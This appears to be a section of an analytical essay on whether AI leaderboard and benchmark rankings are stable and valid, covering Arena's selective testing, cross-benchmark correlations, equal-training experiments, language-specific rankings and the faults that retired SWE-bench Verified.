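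Wang and colleagues show how unreliable it can be to choose the top-ranked option. They tried 26 settings of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on 500 prompts, then tested the settings on three new sets of 500 prompts from the same generator. One automatic scorer ranked the setting that came first on the original prompts 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the new ones. A setting picked at random would have ranked between 13th and 14th on average. For another image model, FLUX.2-klein-4B, the best of 24 settings still ranked between third and sixth on new prompts, but it lost almost all of its improvement over the default setting.

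Arena replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more tests. It also objected that the paper's simulation of selective submission treated real differences between models as luck. The second objection has some force, because when variants really differ, testing many helps a developer find a better one, and releasing that one is ordinary product development. But the winner's rating is still too high on average, because it was chosen partly through luck. The dispute is therefore about how much too high the rating is, which depends on how much the variants differ compared with the error in their ratings.

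The effect would also change the rankings after launch. If the votes from private testing still count, new votes gradually shrink the error from luck. If the rating were a simple average, a model that launched 10 points too high after 3,000 votes would be 5 points too high after 6,000 and 2.5 after 12,000. Its rank would slip even if no competitor improved, and a transition matrix would record this as an ordinary fall. If Arena discarded the earlier votes at launch, the expected bias would disappear. Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes after a fixed date, so it can restrict a rating in this way.

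Arena later required tested and released models to be identical, which addresses the problem that arose when Meta released a different model from the "experimental" Llama 4 it had tested. Under this rule, a developer can still benefit from luck by testing many variants and releasing the one that scores highest.

Unequal exposure is harder to correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as quoted by Landgrebe and Smith (2026) in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Developers of closed models therefore collected more data on what Arena's users ask and which answers they prefer. A developer that trains on such data may win more votes on Arena without improving elsewhere. That gain would persist in new votes, so measuring the model again on Arena would not expose the problem.

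## Whether a stable ranking measures the right thing

Showing whether a ranking is valid requires comparing it with something else, such as a different test or results from real work. Measuring the same models again cannot show this.

### Four combinations

Low churn among unchanged models can go with a valid or an invalid ranking, and so can high churn.

| | Unchanged models keep their order | Unchanged models often change places |
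|---|---|---|
| Measures mostly what people take it to measure | TabArena's ranking of models for tabular data | One month of LiveCodeBench problems |
| Measures something else to a large extent | The One-Word Census, if someone took it for a ranking of quality | Some free-form answers marked by exact match |

The evidence for TabArena comes from *TabBioMed* (2026), a separate collection of biomedical datasets. Thirteen models appear on both leaderboards. The same five of them rank highest on each, and the Kendall's correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Two different tests could hardly agree this well if either were very noisy. But on tasks that involve predicting a number, the correlation was only 0.44, so a ranking can be more valid for some uses than for others.

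LiveCodeBench's monthly problems are new and test the intended skill, but there are too few of them to separate similar models. The One-Word Census ranks models very consistently, but it ranks them by how unusual their answers are, not by quality.

The exact-match example comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks. The paper also compares some of its rankings with those from HELM, an established suite of tests. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where a program compared free-form answers with a fixed label. HELM's prompts included a few worked examples and the paper's did not, so the rankings probably depended partly on which models answered in the expected format. These figures are very rough because only three models were in both sets of results.

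A single edition's ranking cannot be highly valid if it is unreliable. If the errors are random and the reliability is $R$, the correlation between the scores and the models' true ability is at most $\sqrt{R}$. A reliability of 0.64 therefore limits the correlation to 0.8. Averaging many editions removes random error, but not a fault that recurs in every one.

### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a mean of 0.79 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

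Noise lowers such correlations. If two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$. With a reliability of 0.9 for each, an observed correlation of 0.73 would imply a true one of 0.81. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding test questions relevant to a particular use, allows for noise by also ranking models on two random samples from the same benchmark. The agreement between those two rankings shows how much is possible with that number of questions. Only agreement below that level suggests that two tests measure different things.

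Two benchmarks can also take the place of the two dates in a transition matrix, and M then measures how much the order depends on the test. Suppose the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, and each test splits the models into a top and a bottom half. A model is in the same half on both tests with probability $\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin r$, which gives

$$M=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r=1-\tau$$

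because Kendall's $\tau$ for such scores is $\frac2\pi\arcsin r$. The Spearman correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data corresponds to an M of about 0.4. By the usual standards the benchmarks agree strongly, yet switching from one to another would still produce considerable movement.

When scores on many tests rise and fall together, a single number can summarise much of the data. Psychologists have studied this pattern in human test scores since 1904 and call the common element a general factor. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. In Zhu's data, this sum, called the first component, accounts for 79 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models from the same site, and one factor accounted for 75 percent.

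Individual models can rank differently on two tests even when a very large general factor underlies the scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) is an audit of cybersecurity tests in which one component explained 95 percent of the variation. Yet two of the tests, both of which measured how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, produced rankings of the same ten models with a Kendall's correlation of only 0.29. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. The tests used incompatible rules for extracting and marking answers.

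Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points to a test that includes results for models ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the general factor.

Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, with variance $V$, and a part specific to the test, with variance $S$. The correlation between two tests is then $V/(V+S)$, so a correlation of 0.79 means that $V$ is about 3.8 times $S$. If the standard deviation of general ability were half as large among models released at about the same time, with $S$ unchanged, $V$ would be a quarter as large and the correlation would fall to 0.48. Benchmark scores could therefore correlate strongly across several years of models but much less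 among the current leaders.

The direct evidence for such a fall is weak. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the first factor's share of the common variation dropped from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty range included no drop. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent in 2023–24 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. The later figure rests on only four models, which allow at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common.

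### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks may disagree partly because models are unequally prepared for them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one family of models can appear better than another because its developer trained it more on tasks like those in the benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested what happens to rankings when every model gets the same preparation.

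They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks in subjects such as commonsense reasoning, maths and medicine. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice data, chose its best version using separate questions, and then ranked the models on the test itself. This required 1,464 trained versions.

| | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's correlation between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
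| Pairs of models in opposite orders, ignoring ties | 24% | 12% |
| Correlation between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average correlation of NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. By the formula above, M between two typical benchmarks would fall from about 0.48 to 0.24.

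The training might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models before the extra training by how well they predicted text written in 2025. These models had not been trained to follow instructions. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the later benchmark rankings, so most of the order existed before the extra training. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.51.

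The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rose with the amount of computing used to train them. Such a wide range makes agreement easier, as it does with release dates. The study could not include commercial models whose developers don't allow this kind of training, so it provides little evidence about the order at the top of Arena.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used a different method, which needs only one labelled example, to make two maths rankings much more consistent. They also found that when they trained one model on practice data, its accuracy on the maths test MATH500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on which data they used. Their own method almost eliminated the average 27-point lead that specially trained versions of a maths model had over the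 original, though one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead.

Whether unequal preparation makes a ranking invalid depends on what the ranking is used for. For someone who will use a model as released, good preparation for similar tasks is part of the model's quality. Someone who plans to train a model further may do better with a ranking made after all the models have received equal training. The order of released models on a leaderboard can change because one developer prepared for the test, even if the ranking after equal training stays the same.

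### Common ability or common bias

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for agreement between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

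The post finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The general component captured about half the variation in this dataset, and a second component separated models good at acting as agents from models better at vision and maths. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude. This component was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with the lasting strengths and weaknesses that some developers show on Arena.

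Shared training data could also make models alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on the test, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That result is harder to interpret, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

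Mistakes common to all models cannot explain why benchmarks rank them similarly, because a question that every model misses lowers every score by the same amount. A bias can produce agreement only if it favours the same models on several tests. Unequal preparation could do this, but in Zhang and colleagues' data it mostly reduced agreement, since the rankings agreed more once it was removed.

Wrong answer keys are a more plausible source of false agreement. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, has a public development set and a hidden test set. *SALUS* (2026) calculated that if the hidden set were a clean, independent check, the system rankings on the two sets should have a Kendall's correlation of about 0.41, because many systems have nearly equal scores. The actual correlation was 0.664, which according to *SALUS* is consistent with the same labelling errors in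 both sets. A system that had learned to reproduce those errors would do well on both.

Splitting a benchmark in half cannot detect faults that both halves share. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats a random split as the weakest check of whether a ranking carries over to new situations. A ranking that fails this check has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that it will carry over.

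### One ranking for groups that disagree

Some rankings are unstable because they combine groups with different but steady preferences. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and others to votes in particular languages, language families and types of task. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. A set of five rankings predicted 96 percent of the votes within a chosen margin of error, compared with 21 percent for the overall ranking.

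Differences between groups of voters can look like noise in a combined ranking. In an invented example, two language groups each cast 500 votes on models A and B in every edition of a leaderboard. A wins 80 percent of the votes in one group, and B wins 80 percent in the other. The combined votes split about evenly, so chance decides which model leads the combined table. Within each group, the winner's share has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points, so the order almost never reverses. From one edition to the next, the Shorrocks index M would average about 1 in the combined table and about 0 in each group.

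The combined order can also change without any noise. If the first group's share of the votes rises from 48 to 52 percent, A's overall win rate rises from 48.8 to 51.2 percent and A overtakes B, even though the models and each voter's preferences are unchanged. Measuring each group again can distinguish a real disagreement between groups from a random one, because only a real disagreement recurs.

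The language differences in the Arena data may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. Moondra and colleagues emphasise that most decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same two models, but this also happens when everyone has the same mild preference. If every group preferred A to B 60 percent of the time, 80 percent of the votes would cancel. Small groups can also produce extreme rankings by chance, and some rankings may rest on as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model. Language groups did produce wider gaps between models than random groups of votes, which is better evidence that language matters. A stronger test would rank the models on half of each group's votes and use that ranking to predict the other half.

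Averaging over tasks can hide differences too. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings. The study varied both the datasets and the method of combining scores, and few models stayed strong across all the tasks. The model bge-m3 was consistently strong at matching translated sentences in all five languages examined in detail, while bilingual-embedding-large was the most robust choice for retrieving documents.

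### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had serious faults that changes in model rankings would probably not have exposed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable test of whether models can fix real software problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. A model is given a problem report and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests.

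OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found material faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests required a detail that the task did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for features that the task description left out.

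The second problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks come from public code, which many developers use for training. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent.

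Neither fault necessarily makes models change rank. A task that every model fails lowers all the scores equally, and a model that has memorized an answer will probably give it again next time. The following invented example has 418 sound tasks and 82 faulty ones.

| Model | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 31 | 361 |
| B | 345 | 5 | 350 |

If both models solve the same tasks on every rerun, A leads by 2.2 points each time and M is 0, even though B is better on the sound tasks. Redrawing the tasks at random would not correct this, since each draw would contain about the same share of faulty tasks. Redrawing can show that a lead is uncertain, as Xu and colleagues found for the 13 entries in the top tier, but not that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

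OpenAI began to question the benchmark because the best scores were improving more slowly and one of its models had solved tasks that it shouldn't have been able to solve. To confirm the faults, it had to inspect the tasks directly and try to extract remembered answers from models. Comparing the ranking with one from newly written tasks might also have helped, if the models that remembered the most had dropped several places. But if remembering answers had helped every model equally, the two rankings would have had the same order.

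OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Ganhotra dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot use them to re-rank the models on the sound tasks.

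### Predicting results outside the benchmark

The most useful check is whether a ranking predicts outcomes people care about outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) separates this from a stricter requirement, that a benchmark also add information beyond a model's general capability. A specialised test could predict real results well and still be redundant if a general leaderboard predicted them equally well.

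*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the effects of changes at a company, offers some evidence that a benchmark ranking can match performance on real cases. The paper ranked 12 models on the benchmark and then on forecasts of real company changes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. In 89 percent of pairs, the model that ranked higher on the benchmark also forecast real changes better. Two common alternative rankings picked the better forecaster in a smaller share of pairs.

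The evidence is still limited. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. A test of whether the models differed at all in forecasting real changes was inconclusive (p = 0.07). The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had nearly equal scores, and Sonnet, second on the benchmark, came fifth.

To test something closer to everyday work, Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic tasks from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation between models. A three-factor representation explained 81 percent, so the separate scores contain a little information that the average leaves out. Doing well on these benchmarks still may not carry over to a real job.

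The strongest historical case for rankings is still Hardt's example of the image classifiers that largely kept their order on new data. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that support it, including a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and co-authors tested existing classifiers on a new test set. A ranking can stay correct even when the old scores are poor predictions of the new ones, if the errors are about equal for all models. For example, if every model scores ten points lower on a harder test, their order doesn't change.

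*TabBioMed* shows that this can still happen with current models, at least for tabular data. Language models as released fit the pattern less well. Image classifiers of that period had mostly learned from the same training images, whereas each language model developer chooses its own data. Zhang and colleagues roughly recreated the earlier conditions for language models, and much of the earlier agreement returned. Outsiders usually cannot run this experiment on the leading commercial models, whose scores are also the closest together.
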